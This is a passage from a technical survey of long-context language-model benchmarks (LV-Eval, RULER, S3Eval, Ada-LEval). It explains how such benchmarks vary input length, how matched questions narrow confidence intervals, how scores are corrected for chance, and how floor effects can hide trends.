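In the Hardness set, answers generally got worse from easy to hard questions, while citation scores showed no clear trend. GPT-4o's own scores are not informative, because the questions were grouped by how well it answered them. On NarrativeQA, it scored 100 on easy questions and 19.2 on hard ones, while Llama-3.1-70B scored 94.2 and 24.6. Llama's lead on the hard questions does not show that it is better at them, because that group consists of questions GPT-4o answered badly. The other models' scores are better evidence that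 these questions were hard in general.

The Length and Hardness sets may also be the same items sorted in two ways. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o averages 93.5 over the three lengths and 93.5 over the three difficulty groups. Llama-3.1-8B averages 78.0 over both, and the averages also match for several other models and tasks. If the items are the same, Tang and colleagues could have reported a score for every combination of length and difficulty. Unlike their separate tables, those scores would show whether extra text does more harm to hard questions.

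### How matching makes a drop easier to detect

Asking the same questions at each length also makes the measured drop more precise. Suppose a model answers 200 questions at two lengths, and its accuracy falls from 70% at the shorter length to 60% at the longer one. At the longer length, it misses 26 questions it had answered correctly and correctly answers 6 it had missed.

| | Correct at the longer length | Wrong at the longer length | Total |
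|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at the shorter length | 114 | 26 | 140 |
| Wrong at the shorter length | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The standard error of the drop is roughly how far the measured drop would typically be from the true drop if the tester drew another 200 questions of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for comparing two models, and they work equally well for comparing one model at two lengths.

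If the tester had used a separate sample of 200 questions at each length, the errors of both scores would add up:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points.

With matched questions, the tester can work with the change on each question: −1 for a lost answer, +1 for a gained one and 0 for the other 168. The average change is −0.10. Its variance is the share of answers that changed minus the square of the average change, or 32/200 − 0.10² = 0.15. The standard error is then:

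√(0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 4.6 to 15.4 points with matched questions and 0.7 to 19.3 points with separate samples. Separate samples would need 600 questions at each length, three times as many, to give the narrower interval.

The benefit is clearer for smaller drops. If the model had lost 22 answers and gained 9, its accuracy would have fallen by 6.5 points. The matched interval would be about 1.1 to 11.9 points, which excludes zero. With separate samples, the interval would be about −2.7 to 15.7 points, so the tester could not rule out that accuracy had not dropped.

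Matching helps because a question that is easy at one length tends to be easy at the other. If the answers at the two lengths were unrelated, the model in the first example would lose about 56 correct answers and gain about 36, and the standard error would be 4.7 points again.

Some of the 32 changed answers may have nothing to do with length, because a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons this variation between runs is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, the difference between two typical models had to be about 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing, and about 8 with it. Pairing and averaging over many runs together reduced this to 2 to 4 points. A tester who runs each question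 several times at both lengths can also see which answers change when the length does not.

The calculation assumes 200 different questions, so it does not apply to LV-Eval's needle datasets. Their 200 items per level test how well a model finds one fact at 200 positions, but not how well it would find other facts. Accounting for such dependence between items can increase the standard error. Miller found that it tripled on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage.

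A similar mistake is to treat LV-Eval's 8,645 contexts as independent results, when they include five versions of each question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) faces a similar problem with paraphrases of one question. It estimates its error by repeatedly resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases. A tester using LV-Eval could likewise resample all five versions of a question together.

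### Limits of preset levels and added text

LV-Eval has fixed length levels, so users cannot see how a model performs between or beyond them. Qwen2.5-72B's score fell from 35.1 at the 128,000-word level to 22.7 at the 256,000-word level, but there is no level in between to show where the drop began. The longest English contexts have about 340,000 tokens, roughly a third of what a model with a million-token window accepts. Adding a longer level would require no new questions, but it would require more distractor documents and another test of every model.

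The design also limits which questions a benchmark can include. The evidence has to fit into the shortest context, so a question about how a character changes over a 200,000-word novel cannot have a 16,000-word version. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that LV-Eval has no summarisation tasks.

Longer contexts also contain more distractor text. LV-Eval's longest contexts are about 16 times as long as its shortest, and nearly all of the added text is distractors.

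The added text may also be unlike a real long document. A long contract defines its terms once and refers back to them throughout, while an LV-Eval context consists of separate passages in shuffled order. L-CiteEval's name filter makes the padding less likely to interfere with the answer, but it also removes a common difficulty of real documents, in which the same people and companies appear repeatedly.

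## Generators that build an input of any requested length

To find where Qwen2.5-72B's score starts to drop between LV-Eval's two longest levels, a tester would have to build a new level. With a generator, the tester could request inputs of 150,000 and 200,000 tokens. The generator also supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to read the inputs or write questions about them.

### The common algorithm

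Most generators follow roughly the same steps:

1. Take a target length from the user and subtract the tokens needed for the instructions, the question and the model's reply.
2. Create the evidence and work out the answer from it. This is easy when the program has invented the evidence itself.
3. Add other material until the input is as close to the target as possible without exceeding it.
4. Place the evidence in that material and save the item with its answer.

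The tester can make as many items as they want by repeating the steps with new random choices. If they publish the random seed, the number that determines those choices, others can recreate the items.

A program has to count a text's tokens to get its exact length. In *Add RULERv2*, the GitHub user hsiehjackson (2025) contributed code for RULER's successor that uses binary search to find how much text to add. The program tries an amount in the middle of the possible range, counts the tokens, discards the half that can't contain the best amount, and repeats. For a range of zero to 10,000 sentences, this takes about 14 counts.

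The same code can count tokens with the tokenizers of several companies' models. If a tester uses each model's own tokenizer, two models tested at 128,000 tokens may get different amounts of text. If the tester uses one tokenizer for all models, the models get the same text, but that text may take up more of one model's context window than another's.

Some testers also check that models can solve the task when the input is short. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses a generator whose questions each require combining two facts placed separately in the text. With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, every frontier model tested gave the right answer and the right evidence in at least 98 of 100 trials. The paper concludes that any lower score on longer inputs comes from failing to find or combine the facts, because the questions are clear. The check rules out badly written questions,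 but it can't show whether the length of the added text or its content causes the failures.

### One item worked by hand at two lengths

Variable tracking, one of RULER's tasks, shows the algorithm at work. The program gives a number to one variable, then copies it from variable to variable:

```
VAR AQX = 48213
VAR BMT = AQX
VAR CRD = BMT
VAR DLW = CRD
VAR EJN = DLW
```

The model has to list every variable with the value 48213. The correct answer is AQX, BMT, CRD, DLW and EJN. The program can supply this answer because it generated the chain.

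The added text is a block of five short sentences, beginning "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", which the program repeats as often as necessary. A block has 19 words and five full stops, or about 24 tokens. Suppose the chain takes 50 tokens and the instructions and question take 100. (RULER also puts a solved example at the start, which this calculation leaves out.)

| | Target of 4,000 tokens | Target of 128,000 tokens |
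|---|---|---|
| Tokens left for noise | 3,850 | 127,850 |
| Blocks that fit | 160 | 5,327 |
| Total length | 3,990 | 127,998 |
| Chain's share of the input | 1.3% | 0.04% |
| Average noise between two statements | 640 tokens | 21,300 tokens |

The last row assumes that the five statements divide the noise into six stretches of equal average length.

A person would solve both versions the same way, by finding the number, noting that AQX holds it, looking for the statement that copies AQX, and continuing to the end of the chain. The longer version has the same steps and variables but more filler text about grass and sky.

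Because the text contains only five variables and all of them belong in the answer, a model could also copy every name that follows the word VAR without tracing anything. A second chain that starts from a different number would make this shortcut less useful, because the model would have to separate five correct names from five wrong ones. The second chain would take another 50 tokens, so the program would leave out two blocks of noise to keep the input about the same length. The tester can therefore vary the number of chains to change the task's complexity without changing its length.

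### RULER's four task families

RULER has 13 tasks in four families: retrieval, variable tracking, word counting and question answering. For each, the table shows what grows with the input and what the tester can set separately.

| Task | Grows with length | Set separately | Value in the 2024 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (8 tasks) | Size of the haystack | Type of needle and haystack; number of needles and of requested values | One or four needles, or a haystack made entirely of needles |
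| Variable tracking | Amount of noise | Number of chains; number of copying steps | One chain, four steps |
| Common words | Number of different uncommon words | Number of common words; how often each kind of word appears | Ten common words, 30 times each; uncommon words, three times each |
| Frequent words | Total number of words | How quickly frequency falls from one word to the next | α = 2.0 |
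| Question answering (2 tasks) | Number of distractor paragraphs | Source of the questions | SQuAD and HotpotQA |

In the eight retrieval tasks, each needle links a key to a value, for example by stating that the magic number for "long-context" is 12345. Three of the tasks hide a single needle: a number in repeated noise sentences, a number in essays by the programmer Paul Graham, or a 32-digit identifier in the same essays. A fourth adds three needles with other keys as distractors. In two more, the model has to return four values, either all for one key or one for each of four keys.

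In the remaining two tasks, the whole haystack consists of distractor needles. If a needle takes about 20 tokens, an input of 4,000 tokens has about 200 needles and an input of 128,000 has about 6,400. Lengthening these inputs therefore always adds more needles that look like the right one.

Hsieh and colleagues intended variable tracking as a minimal version of following a person or thing that a text calls by different names. Their tests used the single chain from the worked example, so the shortcut was available. Scoring by recall also helps a model that takes the shortcut, because RULER checks the reply for the required names and does not penalise extra ones. However, the prompt does tell the model that there are five required names.

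In the common-words task, the model reads a numbered list and names the ten words that appear most often. These ten words fill 300 entries however long the list is, and uncommon words fill the rest. A list of 1,000 entries has room for about 233 different uncommon words, and a list of 30,000 has room for 9,900. The common words' share falls from 30% to 1%, but each of them still appears ten times as often as any uncommon word.

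In the frequent-words task, the counts themselves grow. The program fills the text with made-up words whose frequencies follow a Zeta distribution. In a text of *N* words, the *k*-th most frequent word appears about

*N* / (*k*^α ζ(α)) times,

where ζ(α) is a constant that makes the frequencies add up to *N*. The top-ranked word is replaced by dots, which the model has to ignore, so the answer is the words ranked second, third and fourth. With α = 2, ζ(α) is about 1.645.

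| Rank | Share of the text | Count in 1,000 words | Count in 30,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (in the answer) | 15.2% | 152 | 4,559 |
| 3 (in the answer) | 6.8% | 68 | 2,026 |
| 4 (in the answer) | 3.8% | 38 | 1,140 |
| 5 (not in the answer) | 2.4% | 24 | 730 |

The fourth word is 1.56 times as frequent as the fifth at either length. Lowering α to 1.5 would reduce that ratio to 1.40 and make the two words harder to tell apart.

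Length therefore affects the two counting tasks differently. A model that read only a tenth of the 30,000-word text, spread evenly through it, would see the fourth word about 114 times and the fifth about 73 times, so it could usually still answer correctly. If it read a tenth of the 30,000-entry list, it would see each common word only about three times, and some of the 9,900 uncommon words would probably appear as often by chance.

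For question answering, the program takes questions from HotpotQA and SQuAD and surrounds the paragraphs that go with each one with others from the same dataset. LV-Eval does this too, but here the user can choose any length. Each SQuAD question needs only one paragraph. People wrote the answers when they made the datasets, so the program does not work them out.

Hsieh and colleagues began with 18 versions of the tasks, tested eight open models on them, and dropped versions whose scores closely tracked those of others in the same family. They also chose tasks on which most models did reasonably well at 4,000 tokens, to leave room for scores to fall. They warn that high scores on these tasks don't mean models handle short inputs perfectly, since harder settings gave much lower scores at that length.

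### Yi-34B on harder versions of the same tasks

Most published RULER scores come from tests with one setting per task, where only the input length varies. Hsieh and colleagues also varied the settings for one model, Yi-34B, a 2023 model with a context window of 200,000 tokens. Their inputs ran up to 256,000 tokens. Two versions of a task can still be compared at that length, because both inputs exceed the window by the same amount.

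With the published settings, longer inputs lowered Yi's scores much more on some tasks than on others. Between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, its average fell from 98.2% to 90.2% on retrieval, from 99.8% to 76.8% on variable tracking, and from 91.4% to 43.4% on word counting.

Changing the settings lowered its scores further:

- **Type of needle.** Yi was almost perfect when a needle linked a word to a number. It did worst with 32-digit identifiers, and beyond 128,000 tokens it sometimes returned only part of one.
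- **Distractor needles.** Scores fell steadily as the number of distractor needles rose. At 256,000 tokens, a haystack made entirely of needles cost about 40 points. Yi often returned a value from close to the right needle, so it seems to have found roughly the right place but not the exact key.
- **Number of values requested.** Asking for eight values instead of one cost about 15 points. When several values belonged to one key, Yi often repeated some and left out others.
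- **Variable tracking.** More copying steps and more chains both lowered the score. Yi's mistakes included empty answers and variables from the wrong chain.
- **Word frequencies.** Yi failed to name the most frequent words as α fell and their frequencies became more similar.

The effect of length depended on the task's complexity. With more copying steps, Yi's score fell steadily as inputs grew, while with more chains, most of the drop came beyond 128,000 tokens. A tester who used one chain would have measured a smaller effect of length than one who used several, and both measurements would be correct for their settings.

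Some failures had little to do with the skill the task was meant to test. In the common-words task at 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of Yi's output was copied from the solved example at the start of the prompt, which did not happen with short inputs. When Hsieh and colleagues removed the example, the model copied the beginning of the input instead. Mistral-7B sometimes answered with words that are common in English, such as "the" and "a", without counting the words on the list. A tester has to read a model's replies to find out whether it miscounted or did not count at all, because the score does not distinguish the two.

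As the number of distractor paragraphs in the question answering task grew, Yi's score approached its score with no text. Its wrong answers sometimes matched those it gave without the text. Hsieh and colleagues attribute this to the model relying less on the input and more on what it had learned in training.

RULER reported one score per length, without showing how results depended on where the evidence was. Two models could therefore have the same score at 128,000 tokens even if one missed needles in the middle of the text and the other missed a few everywhere.

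### RULER at greater lengths and in later versions

RULER was still in use in late 2026, at lengths well beyond those of the original tests. *You don't need long context* (2026) ran all 13 tasks at 256,000 and 500,000 tokens. NVIDIA, where Hsieh and colleagues developed the benchmark, offers ready-made versions at lengths up to 512,000 tokens and versions that require the user to specify a length. The ready-made versions make it easy for different testers to use the same lengths, while the others let a tester try lengths in between.

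*RULERv2* makes complexity part of the standard test. It has three groups of tasks: finding one needle among many, finding several values for one key, and answering questions about several documents. Each group has four levels, from basic (simple retrieval) to hard (solving a problem). If a model passes the basic level but fails the hard one at the same length, the tester knows that it can find text in an input of that size. The original benchmark's 13 tasks are harder to use in this way because they do not form such a series.

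Jain and Velingker's generator lets the tester vary several sources of difficulty separately. The context is a list of words, and the model has to find runs of neighbouring words that meet a condition. The tester can make the condition logically more complex, add decoys that nearly meet it, or enlarge the search space. Closed models with a high reasoning setting handled more complex conditions reasonably well when each condition concerned only one item. Jain and Velingker did not test longer lists of correct answers, one of the settings in which the Yi model did poorly in RULER.

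### S3Eval's random tables and queries

S3Eval has a model work out the result of a query on a random table. The queries are in SQL, the standard language for databases. One of Lei and colleagues' examples is "SELECT severity FROM table ORDER BY bierce DESC LIMIT 1", which returns the entry in the "severity" column from the row with the highest value in the "bierce" column.

The column names are random English nouns, and the cells contain random strings of 5 to 12 letters, whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, or dates. The table has no real meaning, so a model can't answer questions about it from general knowledge. The user can also set how often values repeat within a column.

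A second part of the program writes the query using a grammar, a set of rules for combining parts of SQL into valid statements. One rule, for example, lets a query combine a column to select with a condition on the rows, and another adds a sorting instruction. The program then fills in names and values from the table. The user can choose which SQL keywords may appear, how many conditions and calculations the query has, how deeply queries can be nested, and where in the table the answer is. The program runs the query on the table to get the correct answer and requires the model's answer to match it exactly.

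Input length depends on the number of rows, with the number of columns held fixed. In one set of tests, tables with 15 rows and eight columns gave inputs averaging 1,200 tokens.

The effect of adding rows depends on the query. If the answer is the value next to one particular string, the new rows are distractors and only add text to search. If the answer is the highest number in a column, the new rows are evidence and add more work, because the model has to check every one.

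Lei and colleagues also changed the task while keeping the length the same. In one example, five of a table's 30 rows match the query. Those rows are spread through the table in the "sparse" version and next to each other in the "dense" version. Both versions have the same rows, query and answer. Both models tested, ChatGPT and a Llama 2 model with an extended context window, did much better on dense tables than on sparse ones.

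The type of query mattered even more. ChatGPT's accuracy was 79.6% on queries that only filter rows, 38.4% on queries that count values, add them up, or find the highest or lowest in a column, and 24.8% on queries that sort the rows and return an entry from the first row, as in the "severity" example. On queries that compare two numbers, all four models tested scored between 44.8% and 46.6%, which is no better than guessing because the answer is either true or false.

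Some settings did not have the expected effect. Adding conditions to a query should make it harder, but ChatGPT's results did not follow that pattern. Lei and colleagues suspect that models look for strings that occur together instead of checking each condition, in which case extra conditions could give them more strings to look for. A tester should therefore check that a complexity setting makes the task harder.

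The program can write the table as an ordinary grid, with the column names at the top, or repeat the column name before every value ("shucks is 12"). Repeating the names makes the input longer without adding any information, but models did better with this format, probably because they no longer had to work out which column a value belonged to.

### S3Eval's results by length

S3Eval can generate inputs of any length, but its standard release is a fixed dataset that covers all of its query templates. Inputs in this dataset range from 2,000 to 40,000 tokens and are scored in two bins. The models below date from 2023 and early 2024.

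| Model | Context window (tokens) | Under 4k | 4k–40k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32K | 32,768 | 68.4 | 43.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16,384 | 39.9 | 16.2 |
| Code Llama 70B | 16,384 | 33.9 | 8.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 32,768 | 33.7 | 14.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32,768 | 31.5 | 11.1 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 4,096 | 30.0 | 8.8 |

Every model did much worse in the longer bin, but that bin covers a tenfold range of lengths. Its longest inputs exceed the context windows of all these models, and almost none of its inputs fit in LLaMA-2's window. Part of the drop may therefore be due to window size, as with ChatGLM3 on LV-Eval.

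The program's flexibility let Lei and colleagues run a more detailed test, with 500 items at each of several lengths up to 16,000 tokens. They used only the simplest type of query, which selects a value from rows that meet one condition. The table shows accuracy for models from 2023.

| Model | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-1.3-100K | 97.2 | 96.8 | 91.8 | 85.2 |
| ChatGPT | 96.8 | 95.2 | 80.3 | 68.7 |
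| LongLlaMA-7B | 82.4 | 62.8 | 24.4 | – |
| Yarn-LLaMA2-13B | 76.3 | 57.0 | 40.6 | 25.1 |
| XGen-7B | 51.6 | 41.8 | 25.4 | – |
| LongChat-13B | 48.6 | 39.0 | 26.3 | 19.5 |
| RWKV-Raven-14B | 10.5 | 7.4 | 6.2 | – |

Claude and ChatGPT scored almost the same at 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, but were 11.5 points apart at 8,000 and 16.5 at 16,000. LongLlaMA led Yarn-LLaMA2 by about 6 points at the two shortest lengths and trailed it by 16 at 8,000. Yarn-LLaMA2, which had a nominal window of 128,000 tokens, is the only model with results beyond 16,000. Its accuracy fell to 12.0% at 80,000 tokens, with more than half of the drop occurring by 8,000. A single score for inputs from 4,000 to 40,000 tokens would not have shown these changes.

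The two tests also show how much the choice of query affects scores. ChatGPT scored 68.7% on simple queries at 16,000 tokens. GPT-3.5-Turbo, probably a version of the same model, scored only 39.9% on the standard mix of queries, even though those inputs were shorter than 4,000 tokens. An S3Eval score at a given length therefore means little without the query settings.

### Ada-LEval's sorted passages and competing answers

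Wang and colleagues built Ada-LEval from human-written text. A program arranges the text and sets the input length, but the correct answers come from the source.

The first task, TSort, takes four consecutive passages from a book and shuffles them. The prompt also includes short excerpts of the text before and after the four passages. The model has to restore the original order, and an answer with any passage out of place is wrong. The books come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Wang and colleagues removed chapter numbers, which would have revealed the order, and left out poetry and novels written as letters, whose order is less fixed.

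There are four passages at every length, so the passages themselves have to grow:

| Input length | Longest passage allowed (tokens) | Text before and after (tokens each) | Items available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2k | 350 | 200 | 5,123 |
| 4k | 800 | 300 | 5,451 |
| 8k | 1,750 | 400 | 5,324 |
| 16k | 3,700 | 500 | 4,957 |
| 32k | 7,700 | 500 | 2,206 |
| 64k | 15,700 | 500 | 1,658 |
| 128k | 31,700 | 500 | 782 |

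At the longest setting, an input contains four passages of 31,700 tokens each and two surrounding pieces of 500 tokens each, for a total of 127,800 tokens. The program ends each passage at a paragraph break, so most inputs are slightly shorter than the maximum.

TSort has no distractor text in the usual sense, because all four passages belong in the answer. Longer passages give the model more events and names for working out their order, but the most useful clues may be at the ends of passages, tens of thousands of tokens apart. It is hard to predict which effect matters more.

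The second task, BestAnswer, gives the model a programming question and a growing list of candidate answers. The questions come from the programming help site Stack Overflow, where the person who asks a question can mark one reply as accepted. The model has to pick that reply. Wang and colleagues chose the accepted answer over the one with the most votes because votes also depend on when an answer appeared and who wrote it. But the accepted answer is one person's choice, and another candidate may be just as good.

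Wang and colleagues collected popular Stack Overflow questions under 23 tags, the site's labels for topics such as Python or C++. Some of the wrong candidate answers are replies to the same question that were posted before the accepted answer. The rest are answers to similar questions, and adding more of these makes the input longer. At 16,000 tokens, a question has about 100 wrong candidates.

For inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, two questions count as similar if they share 40% of their tags. Above that length, there are too few similar questions to fill the input, so the program accepts answers to any question that shares a tag. A question about sorting a list in Python might then come with answers about Python web servers, which are easier to rule out. The added answers may be weaker distractors, but there are many more of them.

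Wang and colleagues built 7,526 BestAnswer items at each of the shorter lengths, but only 200 each at 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. To save money, they tested the commercial models on only 50 items at each of these longer lengths, compared with 200 at the shorter ones. A drop in score between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens therefore reflects a different kind of distractor and a much smaller sample as well as a longer input.

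A generator that relies on existing text can run out of it, as BestAnswer did. The number of TSort items also falls from about 5,000 at 16,000 tokens to 782 at 128,000, and those 782 probably overlap, because the program starts a new item every 128 paragraphs at that length. If a paragraph averages 100 tokens, the starting points are about 13,000 tokens apart, so most passages would appear in nine or ten items. RULER's noise and S3Eval's random tables are not limited by the supply of existing text.

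## What else changes in a task when its input grows

A longer input gives a BestAnswer item more candidate answers, while a TSort item still has four passages to put in order. Besides length itself, at least six things can change as an input grows:

- The chance level, which falls if a longer input offers more options to choose from.
- The distractors. There can be more of them, and the added ones can be more or less like the evidence.
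- The share of the input that is evidence, which falls if the tester adds only distractors.
- The position of the evidence. A fact halfway through the input is 500 tokens from the end of a 1,000-token input and 64,000 tokens from the end of a 128,000-token one.
- The amount to count, sort or compare.
- The length of the answer. A list of every spelling mistake in a text usually gets longer with the text.

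In the table, "varies" means that the design does not control the quantity.

| | Sorted bins | LV-Eval (matched questions) | RULER | S3Eval | TSort | BestAnswer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | Same in LongBench v2 (25%) | Near zero | Near zero | Falls on lookups | Same (4.2%) | Falls |
| Number of distractors | Varies | Grows | Grows in most tasks | Grows for lookups | None | Grows |
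| Similarity of distractors to the evidence | Varies | About the same | Same within a task | Same | – | Falls |
| Share of the input that is evidence | Varies | Falls | Falls, except in word counting | Falls for lookups | High throughout | Falls |
| Distance from evidence to question | Varies | Grows | Grows | Grows, unless the user sets the position | Grows | Grows |
| Amount to count, sort or compare | Varies | Same | Grows in word counting | Grows for totals and maximums | Four passages, each longer | Grows |
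| Length of the answer | Varies | Same | Same | Can grow if more rows match | Same | Same |

A model that reasons before answering may write more as the input grows, even when the answer stays short. *Oolong* (2025), a benchmark of counting tasks, found that longer inputs generally led to longer reasoning. This can be a problem if the tester limits the output. *LEAPS*, for example, allowed 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning at every input length. In one of its tasks, a model has to track balls hidden under cups while the cups are swapped. A Qwen model was listing the swaps one by one and had reached number 817 when it hit the limit. The item counted as a failure, but that doesn't show whether the model could have finished with more tokens.

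### Chance level in BestAnswer

A simple formula corrects a score for guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *s* of the questions and picks at random on the rest, where it is right with probability *c*, the chance level. Its accuracy *a* is then

*a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*, which gives *s* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

InternLM2-7b, a small open model, scored 58.6% on BestAnswer at 1,000 tokens and 49.5% at 2,000. Over the same range, the chance level fell from 26.7% to 10.1%. The corrected scores are

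(0.586 − 0.267) / (1 − 0.267) = 43.5% and (0.495 − 0.101) / (1 − 0.101) = 43.8%,

so the nine-point drop disappears. The table applies the formula to three of the models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2024.

| | 1k | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 26.7 | 10.1 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo-0125, accuracy | 73.5 | 73.5 | 65.5 | 56.5 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo-0125, corrected | 63.8 | 70.5 | 63.9 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
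| InternLM2-7b, accuracy | 58.6 | 49.5 | 33.9 | 13.4 | 0.8 |
| InternLM2-7b, corrected | 43.5 | 43.8 | 30.8 | 11.4 | −0.3 |
| LongChat-7b, accuracy | 32.4 | 10.7 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| LongChat-7b, corrected | 7.8 | 0.7 | 1.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell by 29 points, but its corrected score fell by only about 20. LongChat's accuracy fell by 21.7 points between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, but its corrected score fell by only 7.1 because the model was barely better than guessing at 1,000 tokens.

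The correction mostly affects scores on short inputs. From 4,000 tokens upwards, guessing adds so little that corrected and uncorrected scores are close, and the chance level does not explain InternLM2's fall from 30.8% to 11.4% between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The correction matters only for comparisons between lengths, because two models tested at the same length have the same chance level and so stay in the same order.

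The corrected scores are approximate because Wang and colleagues report only the average chance level at each length, but the number of candidates varies by question. *MuseBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand works of art, corrects each question separately and then averages the results. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, makes the same correction with an exam scoring rule that adds one point for a right answer and, for a wrong answer, subtracts one point divided by the number of wrong options.

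The two methods can disagree. Suppose a test has one question with two options and another with 20, and a model answers only one of them correctly. Its accuracy is 50% and the average chance level is 27.5%, so the formula gives 31%. Correcting each question separately gives 47% if the model got the two-option question right, but 0% if it got the 20-option question right, because a wrong answer to a two-option question scores −1.

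### When models do not guess evenly

The main objection to the formula is that it assumes a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options, while in Wang and colleagues' own results, models do neither.

Some models copied the answer from a solved example in the prompt. Claude 2 did so on 55% of the questions at 16,000 tokens, and LongChat did so on 67.4% of the questions at 1,000 tokens. The example's answer was right for about 14% of those questions, roughly half the chance level. The formula therefore subtracts too much at 1,000 tokens for a model that copies when it doesn't know the answer.

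Other models favoured certain positions. When Wang and colleagues put the accepted answer at the front, middle or end of the list, Vicuna-13b scored 81.7%, 0.5% and 0.0% respectively at 8,000 tokens. It seems to have chosen an early candidate almost regardless of its content. A model with this habit scores at about the chance level if the right answers are spread evenly over the list, but above or below it if they are bunched.

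The position results also show how much the effect of length can depend on where the evidence is. As the input grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, GPT-4-Turbo-1106 improved from 76.5% to 90.0% with the accepted answer at the front, but fell from 57.5% to 40.5% with it at the end.

A third possibility is that a model rules out some candidates and guesses among the rest. Suppose all the candidates at 1,000 tokens are replies to the question, and the model can always tell that the added ones answer a different question. Its chance of guessing right would then stay at 26.7% however long the list became. Under that assumption, GPT-4-Turbo-0125's corrected score falls from 63.8% at 1,000 tokens to 24.3% at 16,000, a drop of about 40 points. InternLM2's drop between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens also reappears, at about 12 points.

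The same GPT-4-Turbo scores are thus consistent with a loss of 20 points if the model guesses evenly, 29 if it never guesses, and 40 if it guesses only among the replies to the right question. Its accuracy was 73.5% at both 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. If it guessed evenly, it must have known the answers to more questions when the list was longer, which is odd. It more likely dismissed many of the added candidates, although with only 200 questions the equal scores could be luck. The formula probably understates the decline for strong models.

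### TSort and scores near the floor

TSort avoids the problem of a changing chance level. Four passages can stand in 24 orders, so guessing gives 1/24, or 4.2%, at every length. But most of the models tested in 2024 scored close to that even on the shortest inputs:

| | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo-1106 | 18.5 | 15.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo-0125 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
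| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| InternLM2-7b | 5.1 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Claude 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Chance level | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Only the two versions of GPT-4-Turbo scored high enough at 2,000 tokens to show a decline. The other eight models scored between 0.9% and 5.4%, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's nearly flat line reflects a floor effect and does not mean that it handles longer inputs well. At 32,000 tokens and above, guessing on the 50 items would give about two right answers, and GPT-4-Turbo's scores of 2% to 6% amount to one to three.

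Wang and colleagues also scored the open models without asking them for the order, and got very different results. They put the passages in each of the 24 possible orders and measured the text's perplexity, which is low when a model predicts the text well. The order with the lowest perplexity counted as the model's answer. Vicuna-13b, which had scored 5.4% at 2,000 tokens when asked directly, scored 79.3% with this method, and 89.2% at 8,000 tokens. All five models scored this way did better at 8,000 tokens than at 2,000.

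The models may have seen the books in training, as Wang and colleagues point out. Even so, scores near the floor had hidden an improvement with length. Longer passages probably give more clues to their order, and the models could use those clues when they didn't have to write an answer.

Floor effects also occur in recent models. In *LEAPS*, published in October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and other frontier models often did no better than very simple strategies, such as picking an option at random, on three tasks with inputs of 512,000 tokens. These were the cup task and two that involved keeping count, one of piles of coins and the other of orders in a market. The models might have done far better with code, but they were instructed not to rely on it. Once a model scores no better than these strategies, longer inputs can't reveal any further loss.

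### How much must be found and how hard it is to find

Several of the changes in the first table affect how much evidence a task needs, and others affect how hard the evidence is to find. In *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) argue that benchmark makers should describe tasks by these two properties and not by length alone. They define scope as the smallest amount of information needed to solve the task, and dispersion as how hard that information is to find. Dispersion is higher when the information is obscurely worded, scattered among irrelevant text, or stated in fewer places.

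One paper illustrates scope (how much information a task needs) and dispersion (how hard that information is to find) with tasks based on the Wikipedia article on New York City. Stating the city's population requires one easily found number, so both are low. Counting the article's syllables requires all of the text but no searching, so scope is high and dispersion is low. Determining whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy requires two facts from different places, which raises dispersion. Explaining what makes the city prominent in the world involves both high scope and high dispersion.

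Goldman and colleagues rated existing benchmarks on scope and dispersion and found few tasks that were high on both. The tasks with the greatest scope, such as RULER's common-words task, were artificial and had low dispersion. The paper acknowledges that the ratings were partly subjective, because it leaves open whether to measure information in tokens, sentences or facts.

Whether a needle's scope changes as the input grows depends on how scope is defined. Qin and colleagues, who later measured both properties, define it as a share of the input, so the same needle has less scope in a longer text. Its scope does not change under Goldman and colleagues' definition.

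*Recursive Language Models* (2025) sorts tasks by how the work grows with the input. In a needle test, the work stays constant. In Oolong, it grows in proportion to the input, because almost every line counts towards the answer. In a variant of Oolong about pairs of lines, it grows with the square of the length. For example, 100 lines form 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 lines form 499,500. GPT-5 did well on needle tests with very long inputs, began to fail on Oolong at much shorter lengths, and failed at even shorter lengths on the pairs task. The length at which GPT-5 starts to fail therefore depends on the task.

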